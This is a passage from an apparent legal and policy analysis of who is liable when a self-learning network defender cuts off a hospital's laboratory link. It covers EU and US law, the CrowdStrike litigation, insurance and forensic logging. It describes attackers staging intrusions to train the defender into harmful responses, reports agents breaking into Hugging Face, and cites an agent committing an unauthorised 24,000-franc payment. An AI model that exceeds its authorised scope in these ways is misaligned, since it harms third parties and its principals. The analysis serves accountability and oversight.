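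A water company's defender that could cut off the pumps by mistake looks like a safety component under the new paragraph but an excluded one under the old recital, and an article outranks a recital. One way to reconcile them is to read the recital as covering software that can only affect data. The developer could also argue that a defender which isolates a machine because it learned to do so has neither failed nor malfunctioned. Guidance or a court will have to settle these arguments, and a cautious developer of defenders for water or power companies would assume that its product may be high-risk.

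The other route covers an AI system that is a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if an outside body has to assess that product. Medical devices are an example, so defensive software built into a blood analyser could be high-risk, although the same software on the hospital's network is not.

Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a document in which the Commission expected AI-based cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices to be high-risk, based on the EU's radio equipment rules. The Omnibus has weakened that reading. A product that needs outside assessment solely because of risks other than health and safety, such as interference with radio signals, no longer meets the condition for high-risk classification.

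### Changes determined in advance

If a defender is high-risk because it protects a power company or sits inside a medical device, Article 43 of the act (European Commission, *Article 43*) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same customer keeps using the system. For a system that keeps learning, however, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial if the developer determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

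It isn't clear how specific the description has to be. Three sentences that a developer might write show the range:

- "The defender may change its responses in the light of experience."
- "The defender may change how it chooses among monitoring, isolating and restarting, but it will never isolate a machine on the customer's protected list."
- "After two confirmed intrusions within six months, the defender will isolate a gateway that raises three alerts."

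The last of these is plainly a change determined in advance. But a defender with five possible responses on each of 100 machines has 5¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, so no developer could describe each one. The first sentence permits change but determines nothing. It also could not meet the act's requirement that the documentation explain the technical measures that keep the system compliant as it changes. The middle sentence fixes limits and leaves the learning free inside them, which is probably what the exception has to mean if live learning is to be practical. American regulators of medical devices use a similar idea.

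The instructions for use must include the predetermined changes, so an operator would at least know what it was accepting. The act leaves a gap for other changes, because a developer can hold back an update until the new assessment is finished, but a learned change takes effect immediately. If the software learns unplanned conduct that breaks the rules, it will operate without a valid assessment until someone notices.

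For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, the developer carries out the assessment itself. Where the act requires an outside body, the Omnibus introduces codes showing what each body is competent to assess. One of these codes is for systems that learn from their environment.

### Feedback loops, logs and oversight

According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the act requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The hot stove effect can create such a loop, as it did in the hospital defender's lasting preference for isolation. The text is not limited to bias against people, although lawyers often use "biased" to mean discriminatory. If the rule applied to the hospital's defender, the developer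 would need a remedy such as a periodic human review of any action the defender has stopped taking.

The same article requires systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether the staged intrusions would fall under this requirement, since the attackers supplied genuine experience and the learning worked as designed. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against performance disruptions and identify legal shortcomings in the provisions. Their reading would naturally cover both the staged intrusions and the failing power supply, since both disrupt what the defender does.

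A high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life. Article 12 expressly includes events that help to identify a substantial modification, and the point at which the system began to favour isolation over waiting would seem to be one. Developers and operators must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If the intrusions had come in November and the harm the following June, an operator that kept logs only for the minimum period would already have deleted those needed to explain the harm.

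Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, guard against relying on it too readily, override it and stop it. The operator has to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Nobody has to approve every action, so a high-risk defender can lawfully act on its own, but an analyst with ten seconds and no information would be poor evidence of compliance.

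These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk as products or parts of products. The hospital case would be over before either date.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. A recital to the Omnibus extends this exemption to further units of the same model while the design stays the same. Live learning alters a defender's conduct but arguably not its design, because the reward, the list of actions and the update rule stay the same. A defender sold in November 2027 could therefore change its conduct for years without coming under the act, while one that does not learn after deployment would come under it as soon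 as the developer released a significant redesign. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 regardless.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Defensive software that falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class is still subject to the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which covers products with digital elements whether or not they use AI. That regulation puts intrusion detection and prevention systems, along with firewalls, in class II of its "important" products. Developers cannot certify class II products themselves and must obtain an outside assessment or a European cybersecurity certificate.

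Whether a product belongs to the class depends on its core function. The hospital's defensive software belongs because it detects and responds to intrusions. A general-purpose language-model agent that sometimes defends a network but mostly writes reports might not. The act excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, and products developed exclusively for national security or defence.

The act mainly requires developers to assess cybersecurity risks and keep that assessment up to date, to meet a list of essential requirements, and to deal with vulnerabilities for a support period of normally at least five years. One essential requirement is that a product must minimise its own negative impact on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. The June incident was almost exactly this kind of impact. The requirement applies on the basis of the risk assessment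 and is to minimise the impact, not eliminate it, so one wrong isolation would not prove a breach. But a developer that had never examined how its product's learning might affect connected services would find it hard to show compliance.

A breach of the cybersecurity requirement could also help the patient under the Product Liability Directive, since a court presumes a defect when a product violates a mandatory safety requirement. She would have to persuade the court that the requirement was intended to protect against injuries like hers. That is a fair argument in a hospital, though the requirement is about services and does not mention health.

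The act also obliges developers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of them. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. Defensive software that intruders can train to disconnect a laboratory seems to have such a weakness, even though its code contains no bug. But the developer might not recognise the problem from two ordinary-looking break-ins at one customer, and it has no duty to report the vulnerability until it does.

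The act's reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on sale. Its main requirements start on 11 December 2027 and apply to products placed on the market before then only if they are substantially modified. If learned conduct can count as a substantial modification, a defender could become subject to those requirements by adapting. The hospital's switch to isolation did not change the intended purpose, so it would count only if the new conduct broke the requirement about other services.

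Under the Omnibus, a high-risk defender that satisfies the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act is deemed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Because this covers only cybersecurity, the developer would still have to comply separately with the rule on feedback loops, which is in the part of Article 15 on robustness.

### Software as a product in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and no federal statute settles whether software is a product. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary from 1998, defines a product as tangible personal property but also includes other things that are distributed and used in a similar way. Courts have increasingly looked at the feature that caused the harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida allowed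 product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app rather than the ideas it expressed. Later that year, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would treat AI systems as products under federal law.

The hospital's defender is easier to classify as a product than a chatbot is, because isolating a gateway expresses no ideas. Timing is a harder problem for an American patient, because the Restatement judges defects at the time of sale or distribution. She would have to show that the January design was defective, usually by showing that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. That alternative could be a frozen policy with quarterly retraining or, more cheaply, a ban on isolating clinical machines. The Restatement also recognises a duty to warn after sale in some circumstances, which might help her if the developer had seen other customers'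 defenders develop the same behaviour.

The result is much the same as under the European argument about the update rule, but without a provision that makes learning relevant or removes the defence based on the date of sale. An American laboratory would do no better than a European one, since American product liability generally does not cover purely financial loss.

### Which learned changes the European laws reach

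Legal treatment differs across the four ways a defender can change after release. The table assumes the laws are fully in force, and its AI Act column applies only to a high-risk defender.

| Change | Product Liability Directive | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update from the developer | Developer liable for a resulting defect | New assessment if substantial | New assessment if substantial |
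| Periodic retraining by the operator | Developer liable if it authorised the retraining or can still supply updates | Operator may take over the developer's duties if the change is substantial | Depends on the effect on cybersecurity requirements |
| Live learning | Learning ability counts in judging the defect | Exempt from reassessment within limits set in advance | Depends on the effect on cybersecurity requirements |
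| Notes kept by a language-model agent | Probably the same as live learning | Unclear whether the agent "continues to learn" | Depends on the effect on cybersecurity requirements |

If an operator's retraining makes the operator responsible under the AI Act, the Omnibus still requires the developer to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give technical access for testing. A developer is exempt if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

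Software that adapts by keeping notes is hard to classify under the AI Act, which refers to systems that continue to learn. A developer could argue that a model has learned nothing if its weights are unchanged. That argument should fail because the Act's definition of an AI system concerns the adaptiveness of the whole system rather than its weights. The directive avoids the problem by also covering the ability to acquire new features.

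For an ordinary hospital, the directive is the only one of these laws that directly addresses learned conduct, and it applies after someone has been hurt. The Cyber Resilience Act applies earlier, but it was not written with software that revises its own responses in mind, and its outside assessors will examine the defender before it starts learning. The directive does not cover a change that disrupts a day's work at the laboratory but injures nobody. It also does not cover the period between the second spring intrusion and the June scan, when the defender had learned a dangerous response but nothing had yet triggered it.

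## Who pays under negligence and contract law

The EU's product liability directive covers neither the laboratory's loss nor the hospital's, so both have to rely on contract law or on *negligence*, the law that makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause. The patient may also need negligence law if she wants to sue the hospital.

A negligence claim has four elements: the defendant owed the injured person a duty to take care, the defendant breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person would be, the breach caused a loss, and the loss was of a foreseeable kind. English and American courts both use roughly this list.

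### What reasonable care requires

The patient can establish a duty of care fairly easily. Hospitals owe one to their patients, and manufacturers have owed one to the people who end up using their products since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman sued a drinks maker over a snail in a bottle of ginger beer her friend had bought. The patient didn't use the defensive software herself, but a developer that sells to hospitals can easily foresee that a mistake might hurt patients.

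Breach is harder. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand treated it as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a wrong isolation injures a patient, and that such an injury costs €1 million. The expected loss is €20,000 a year. Forbidding the defender to isolate the gateway might take €1,000 of staff time, so failing to forbid it looks careless unless the extra intrusions let through by the restriction would cost more than €19,000. On these figures, reasonable care would not require paying analysts €400,000 a year to approve every action around the clock. Courts rarely have such numbers, but they often reason this way.

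When software learns after release, P, the probability of harm, can change without anyone modifying the software. After the second spring intrusion, any false alarm would lead to a wrong isolation. If alerts come once a month and five in six are false, the chance of at least one wrong isolation in the following two months is 35 in 36. A hospital that reasonably went without monthly checks in January might therefore be careless to go without them in May, provided it knew about the intrusions and the developer had explained how they could affect the defender.

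The hospital might say that no other hospital makes such checks, which would help its defense but not settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the court still found the tugs' owner at fault, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Reasonable care probably requires the developer to test the update rule before release, tell customers which responses can change, and warn them if another customer's defender learns a harmful response.

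Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, treats harm from agents that exceed their limits as a foreseeable legal risk. It recommends that companies track their use of AI, set guardrails, keep records and practise their response plans. Law firms have an interest in finding legal risks, but the advice to practise is good for a hospital. Staff who had rehearsed getting blood results by telephone could have reduced the harm in June, whether the defender or an attacker had cut the link.

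### Whether the carelessness caused the injury

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Suppose the hospital should have checked the defender's table on the first of each month but never did. If the second intrusion came in mid-May and the scan in mid-June, a check on 1 June would have shown that the defender now preferred isolation, and someone could have intervened. If the second intrusion and the scan both fell between two scheduled checks, checking would have made no difference, and the hospital is not liable for failing to do it.

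A decision can also contribute to the harm without being careless. If the developer had retrained the defender only at the end of March and June, intrusions in April and May would not have changed its response before the scan. So choosing live learning helped cause the injury, but the patient would still have to show that a reasonable hospital would have chosen differently.

She also has to show that the delay, rather than her illness, caused the injury. In *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), a hospital was slow to diagnose a boy's hip injury, but there was a 75% chance that he would have been disabled anyway. Britain's highest court awarded him nothing for the lost 25% chance of recovery. Some American states would compensate him for that lost chance. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) compares the difficulty of proving what AI caused to the difficulty of proving causation in such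 medical cases, and argues that courts can extend existing solutions to AI. The patient here has to prove both what the software caused and what the delay caused.

Foreseeability is less of an obstacle than the debate about responsibility gaps might suggest. Courts generally require that the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy knocked one into the hole. Nobody would have predicted the explosion that followed, but burns were foreseeable, and the boy won. Similarly, the patient needn't show that anyone could have predicted the June scan.

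Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that foreseeability at this general level helps to establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not settle how to divide fault among several parties. The objection is fair, because a court that finds wrong isolations foreseeable must still decide how much the developer and the hospital should each pay.

### When attackers staged the intrusions

If the spring intruders broke in to train the defender to cut off the laboratory, the developer might argue that their crime was the real cause of the injury. A deliberate crime by someone else often breaks the chain of causation, but generally not when the defendant's job was to guard against that sort of crime. A locksmith who fits a faulty lock, for example, can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. Developers sell defenders to deal with attackers, and the hospital installed one for that purpose.

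The developer has a better argument if the intruders' method was new. By 2018, Han and colleagues had shown that false observations could ruin a defender's training, whereas these intruders supplied real ones. That difference probably wouldn't be enough for the argument to succeed, because people who attack hospital networks often want to interrupt services, and that kind of interruption injured the patient.

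The attackers' involvement can still reduce what a careless developer pays. In California, a defendant pays only its own share of an injured person's non-economic loss, such as pain. If a jury put 70% of the fault on attackers nobody had caught, the patient would in practice lose 70% of her damages for non-economic loss. She could still recover all her medical costs and lost earnings from the developer.

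### The laboratory's lost day

In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a metal factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It did not recover £1,767 in lost profit on four further batches that it couldn't start without power. The court treated that lost profit as purely financial loss, which English negligence law usually does not compensate. American courts tend to follow a similar rule.

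The laboratory's lost day is like the four batches. If the disconnection had also ruined samples that a machine was still processing, the laboratory could have claimed for those samples.

One reason for the rule is that financial losses spread widely. Because of the outage, a courier company might also lose deliveries, and a clinic that uses the same laboratory might lose appointments. There are exceptions, for instance when an adviser takes on responsibility for a particular client's money, but that exception may not cover the defender's developer, who may never have heard of this laboratory.

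The laboratory would do better to sue the hospital for breach of contract, if their contract covers the link. Contract claims often don't require proof of carelessness. If the hospital promised to keep the gateway connected 99.9% of the time, that allows less than nine hours of interruption a year, so a full day's interruption is a breach however careful the hospital was. If it promised only to make reasonable efforts, the laboratory would again have to argue that the hospital was at fault. In *AI liability enters the real world*, Penningtons Manches Cooper similarly expects businesses to keep dividing these losses mainly by contract, with negligence law more important where no contract protects them.

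The hospital's own contract claim against the developer depends on what the developer promised. CrowdStrike, for example, typically warrants that its cloud services will perform materially as described in their online documentation. Such a promise may give the hospital little protection when the software learns after release. If the developer documented that the software adapts its responses to new threats, isolating the gateway in June was consistent with that documentation.

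### What California's AB 316 changes

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0. The law's definition of AI covers machine-based systems that vary in autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, so the hospital's defender would probably qualify.

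The section still allows any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, or the fault of any other person or entity.

| Argument | Position under the section |
|---|---|
| The defender chose to isolate the gateway by itself, so its developer did not cause the harm | Barred |
| No reasonable developer could have foreseen this kind of harm | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
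| Prompt blood results would not have prevented the injury | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| The hospital ignored an instruction to protect the gateway | Allowed, as evidence of another party's fault |
| Attackers staged the spring intrusions | Allowed, on causation and on another party's fault |

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It makes no one automatically liable, and the patient must still prove a lack of ordinary care, California's general standard. A good lawyer could also make much of the barred argument in a permitted form, by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the defender would learn instead of saying that the defender acted alone. But arguing foreseeability tends to lead to questions about what the developer tested. A jury also couldn't assign the defender a share of the fault, since software is presumably neither a person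 nor an entity.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The closest litigated case concerns defensive software that crashed its customers' computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, the company released a content configuration update for its Falcon software on 19 July 2024, and certain Windows systems crashed. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) reports that more than 8 million computers crashed and that hospitals were among the organisations disrupted. Delta Air Lines says it lost about $500 million and cancelled more than 7,000 flights.

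Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. Its claims included breach of contract, computer trespass, fraud, strict liability for a defective product, and *gross negligence*, which means failing to take even slight care. CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Delta was trying to get around their contract's limit on damages, as NBC Philadelphia reported. It relied on Georgia's economic loss rule, which TechRadar's *Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to go ahead after okay from Judge* describes as generally preventing *tort* claims (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence) for purely financial losses that arise from a contract. Delta replied that CrowdStrike had also broken duties independent of the contract, such as those under trespass law.

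On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of Delta's case against CrowdStrike continue, including the claims for gross negligence and computer trespass. Delta had alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error, and the judge noted that CrowdStrike's own president had said the company did something "horribly wrong". She did not find CrowdStrike negligent. She was applying what she called the "indulgent standards" of a motion to dismiss, which give Delta's allegations the benefit of the doubt (AirlineGeeks, *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*).

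Reports differ on whether Delta's fraud claim against CrowdStrike survived. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) says a narrowed version did, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says the judge dismissed it along with the product liability and deceptive practices claims. The parties were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike reported on the quarter to 30 April 2026, so no court has decided whether CrowdStrike was at fault.

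The fault came from an update the developer sent, not from anything Falcon learned, so the case closely matches the version of the hospital case in which the developer sends a bad update in May. It is a weaker guide to live learning, where there is no new version to try on one computer first. The hospital would have to complain that the developer never tested the update rule, which is less obviously a failure to take even slight care. The trespass claim would also be harder to repeat, because nobody sent anything to the hospital's network in spring.

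Airline passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, also sued the company. A federal judge dismissed their case in June 2025, ruling that the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims about airline services. The Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal in May. By September a passenger was asking the Supreme Court to hear the case (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*).

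Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* concludes that the ruling effectively shields CrowdStrike from consumer lawsuits over disruption at the companies it serves. That seems too broad, since the judge dismissed the suit under a law about airlines, which would not stop a hospital patient from suing.

### Caps and insurance

CrowdStrike's lawyer told reporters that Georgia law would limit any award to Delta to "single-digit millions of dollars". Delta would then bear more than 98% of the loss it claims. How much Delta recovers therefore depends largely on its claim for gross negligence, because courts in many places are reluctant to let a contract limit a company's liability for its own gross carelessness.

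A similar cap could leave the hospital paying most of the cost of what happened in June. Suppose its contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fee of €100,000, and a court orders the hospital to pay the patient €1 million. The hospital can recover at most €100,000 from the developer, even if the developer was mainly at fault. The patient never signed the contract, so the cap doesn't reduce what she can claim from the developer directly.

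Insurance can shift the loss again. CrowdStrike has offered settlements to some customers over the outage. It calls the amount immaterial and expects its insurers to cover all of it. A customer's own insurer may not pay. United Airlines' cyber insurer has refused to cover the airline's outage losses, saying that third parties have already fully compensated United, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

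Shumaker's *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes the Hacker* advises companies to check their cyber policies for exclusions and lower limits on incidents driven by AI, and warns that some insurers may want evidence of controls before they cover AI agents. The hospital would also have to check its cover for bodily injury, which cyber policies often leave to other kinds of insurance that may in turn exclude cyber incidents. A policy that pays only after an attack might not cover the June incident, because the scan was harmless. The laboratory's policy might pay for interruptions at a business partner, but usually only after a waiting period of several hours, which would use up much of a lost day.

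Live learning complicates insurance because an insurer bases its price on how the defender behaves when it sells the policy, and that behavior can later change. If the policy requires the hospital to report significant changes in its risks, the insurer might argue that the hospital should have reported the new response in May, even though nobody there knew about it.

### Treating the defender like an employee

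Under *vicarious liability*, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If an analyst had carelessly isolated the gateway in June, the hospital would have had to compensate the patient. It seems odd that the hospital could avoid paying by giving the analyst's job to software.

However, vicarious liability depends on an employee having done something wrong, and software owes no legal duty. A court could instead ask whether a reasonable analyst would have isolated the gateway. The patient might still lose, since an analyst who had dealt with two real intrusions might reasonably have done the same. Comparing the software to an employee would therefore prevent the hospital from gaining an advantage by automating, but it would not guarantee the patient compensation.

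Employers also don't pay when an employee has gone off on what lawyers call a frolic, meaning a departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. Yao uses this idea in a framework for AI agents that sorts interactions by how closely the agent follows a plan its user authorised:

- With *pure tool use*, a person controls each step, and ordinary product law applies.
- With *collaborative planning*, the person and the software share the work. If the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor and asks who controlled the work.
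- With *autonomous drift*, the agent departs from anything the user could be said to have endorsed. Yao compares this to an employee's frolic, and also applies strict product liability.

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to find him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. He had authorised it to arrange access but not to make a large payment.

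The framework gives a plausible result when the hospital's defender logs into the laboratory's machine, because the hospital authorised it to protect the hospital's network, not to enter other people's. It is less helpful for the original June isolation. Yao's description of drift includes acting without a confirmation step, which a defender does whenever it works as intended, but the hospital had accepted isolation as one of the actions its defender could take. The framework assumes that a person gives instructions and an agent interprets them, whereas the hospital gave its defender one general task in January, and most of what the defender learned afterwards came from the intruders.

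### Liability without fault

A simpler approach would be *strict liability*, under which whoever runs or supplies the defender pays for the harm it causes, even if they were careful. Common law systems already apply this to some activities, such as blasting with explosives.

The best argument for strict liability is that victims can't easily prove fault in a changing system. To win in negligence, the patient must show what the developer and hospital did, what a careful organisation would have done at each stage, and that this would have prevented the June response. The organisations she is suing hold most of the evidence. If both were careful, or if she can't prove otherwise, she bears the whole loss under negligence law. Strict liability would also make the hospital consider decisions that a court is poorly placed to judge, such as whether it needs live learning at all.

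The best argument against strict liability is that it may deter useful defence. A hospital that stops an intruder also protects the laboratory and everyone else connected to the hospital, but they don't pay for that protection. Suppose a defender saves the hospital €500,000 a year and its neighbours €300,000, but does €600,000 of harm to others through wrong isolations, even with careful use. The net benefit is €200,000. Under negligence law, a careful hospital pays for none of that harm, so it installs the defender. Under strict liability, the hospital would pay €600,000 to save €500,000, so it would not install the defender. But if the harm were €900,000, the defender would do more harm than good, and only strict liability would give the hospital a reason to reject it. Nobody has measured these amounts for a real defender.

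Strict liability for what a defender does could also lead developers to design it to wait. If they paid for every wrong isolation but not for intrusions the defender failed to stop, they would have a reason to raise the defender's penalty for isolation until it almost never isolated anything. To avoid this, the rule would also have to cover failures to act, as the EU directive does for products whose purpose is to prevent damage.

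The law on animals offers an unpromising compromise. In England, a dog's keeper can be strictly liable for some kinds of harm if the keeper knew about the dangerous tendency that caused it. If the same rule applied to the defender, the hospital would have a reason not to look at the table, because knowing about a dangerous tendency could make it liable.

Herbosch argues that AI agents require targeted changes to tort law rather than a complete overhaul. He would make those changes where systems are unusually complex or opaque, or where much of their benefit goes to people who don't pay for them. Defensive software that learns can have all of these features. Complexity and opacity support strict liability, while benefits to others count against it. Herbosch also contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a patient who doesn't know that a hospital is using AI on her. This contrast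 suggests limiting strict liability to bodily injury, because the laboratory could negotiate for compensation in its contract with the hospital but the patient had no chance to negotiate.

In *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, Ciaran Martin (2026), the first head of Britain's NCSC, complains that AI companies keep publishing letters asking governments and the security industry to deal with the consequences of the companies' products. He wants their next letter to set out a realistic framework for legal accountability for what AI agents do in cyberspace. Martin is mainly concerned with agents that escape their makers' control, but defensive software that learns to cut off a laboratory raises the same question of who pays. The companies know best which precautions are technically possible, but they would also be among the defendants, so hospitals, patients and insurers would have good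 reason to want a say in the rules.

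## The records needed to explain a past decision

The patient's lawyer would probably first ask the hospital for the defender's log. An ordinary event log might show that three alerts arrived from the laboratory gateway at 09:12 one day in June, and that the defender isolated the gateway seconds later. That entry proves the defender cut the link, but a frozen policy that had always isolated the gateway after three alerts would have left the same entry, and so would a faulty update sent in May. The log doesn't record which policy was in force or what experience had shaped it, so a court can't use it to decide between a bad design, a bad update and a change learned in spring.

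Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its records after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But when the company disclosed the attack, it didn't know which model was behind it.

### What to keep

*Policy versioning* means giving each version of a policy an identifier and keeping a copy. For a developer's updates, the version number is enough. With live learning, every change to an estimate creates a new version, so the software has to save a copy each time and record the current copy's number beside each action in the log.

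A copy of the defender made after the incident may be misleading. Suppose staff report the June isolation as a disaster and the defender records −12 for it. The value of isolating falls from −4.5 to −6.0, below the −5.6 for waiting, and the defender goes back to waiting. An investigator who copied it the next day and gave it the June alerts would see it wait instead of isolating the gateway.

| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
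|---|---|
| The policy in force at the time | To run it again on the June alerts |
| The observation the defender received | The policy acted on this, not on the true state of the network |
| Its memory at the time | Earlier observations or written notes can change the response to the same alerts |
| Rewards and training data since the last saved copy, with the learning settings | To rebuild missing versions and find out which experiences mattered |
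| The random seed | To repeat any random choices in training or exploration |
| Tamper-proof storage for all of these | An intruder may want to change the history |

The training data is needed because different histories can produce the same final numbers. Two outcomes of −12 moved the value of waiting from −2 to −5.6, but a single outcome of −20 would have done the same. The order of outcomes also matters, since a harmless wait followed by an intrusion gives −3.68, while the reverse order gives −3.2. The hospital should also record who marked each incident as confirmed, and when, because those marks produced the rewards.

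A *random seed* is the number from which a program generates its apparently random choices. If the defender experiments 5% of the time, the seed helps show whether a particular action was an experiment or its preferred choice. Even with the same seed, a large neural network may not train exactly the same way twice, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order.

To reveal tampering, each log entry can include a *hash* of the previous entry, a short code computed from its contents. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute every hash, so the hospital should regularly send the latest one to an outside party, such as its insurer.

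The records also have to cover handoffs between products. If one company's detector raises the alerts and another's defender acts on them, neither log may be enough to explain the decision. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that without a record of what passed between agents, an injured person can hardly show which one caused the harm. She wants regulators to require a log of every handoff that records which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it.

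Research software already keeps some of these records. *PocketAgents* (2026), a library of defensive agents built on language models, controls which of a model's outputs may change the network and classifies how each investigation ended. Its published results can be recomputed from preserved traces. That is a good standard for a developer's claims, though recomputing a result from a trace is easier than repeating the learning that led to it.

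### An inquiry at the hospital

Suppose the hospital kept everything listed in the table. The investigator first gives the June alerts to the January policy, which waits. The investigator then gives the same alerts to the policy saved just before the June incident, which isolates. Since the alerts are identical, the difference in response must come from the policy.

Next she looks for the version where the response changed. With two updates this is easy. If the response had changed once across 1,000 saved versions, she would need about ten replays, because each replay of the middle version rules out half of those left. If the response had changed back and forth, this method would find one of the changes but could miss the others.

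The choice flips at the second spring intrusion. She uses *counterfactual retraining* to check whether the intrusions caused this, going back to the January policy and repeating the learning with parts of the history removed or a setting changed.

| What she changes | Value of waiting | Value of isolating | Response to the June alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5.6 | −4.5 | Isolate |
| Removes both intrusions | −2.0 | −4.5 | Wait |
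| Removes only the first | −4.0 | −4.5 | Wait |
| Removes only the second | −4.0 | −4.5 | Wait |
| Keeps both, but sets the penalty for isolation at 9 | −5.6 | −9.0 | Wait |

Each intrusion was necessary for the June response, and so was the developer's choice of penalty. The table doesn't show how to divide blame between the intruders and the developer, and it can't show whether the intrusions were real.

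The rerun is this straightforward only because the gateway raised no other alerts between the second intrusion and June. Suppose it had raised another set of alerts in late May and the defender had responded by isolating. In a rerun without the spring intrusions, the defender would have waited instead, and there would be no record of what followed. The investigator would have to do the rerun twice, once assuming a harmless outcome and once assuming a real intrusion, and report whether the answer changes.

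Training a neural network gives results that vary by chance, as the retrainings of KEEP by Rice and colleagues showed, so a single rerun proves little. The investigator might train 20 copies with the spring intrusions and 20 without. If 18 of the first group isolate the gateway and only two of the second do, the intrusions very probably led the defender to isolate it. If the numbers are 18 and 15, something else was already making isolation likely.

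### Replay and explanation

Replay shows what a policy would do with a given input. It works as well for a neural network as for a table, and the investigator doesn't need to understand the policy. She can also vary the input, for instance by removing one alert at a time, to see which changes alter the response.

An explanation has to give the reasons for a decision. For the table, she can say that two bad outcomes had made waiting look worse than isolating, and that the penalty for isolating did not account for blood results. A regulator could question both reasons. For a large network, she might have only a list of inputs and responses. Counterfactual retraining can also show which experiences mattered, but not what the network learned from them or how it would respond to a different gateway.

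A hospital that has to write to a patient's family may be tempted to have a language model turn the record into prose. *CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) points out that such an explanation of a learning agent is an inference, not ground truth about what happened. If the hospital uses one, it should check the explanation by replaying the decision. For example, an explanation that attributes the isolation to the third alert is wrong if the policy also isolates after only two alerts.

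### What researchers have tried

Most work on explaining defenders' behaviour is done in simulators. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2023) removed parts of the input to see how much the defender relied on them, a method called feature ablation. This can reveal that a defender depends on something irrelevant, but it describes the finished policy rather than the experience that shaped it.

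Tracking events can reveal wasted actions that an average score would hide. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined two defenders from the CAGE 2 competition by simplifying the descriptions of states and actions and following the important events. The defenders usually cleared an infected machine within one or two steps, but certain important actions had no effect between 40% and 99% of the time. The analysis relied on changes in the simulator's state, which no hospital can observe directly.

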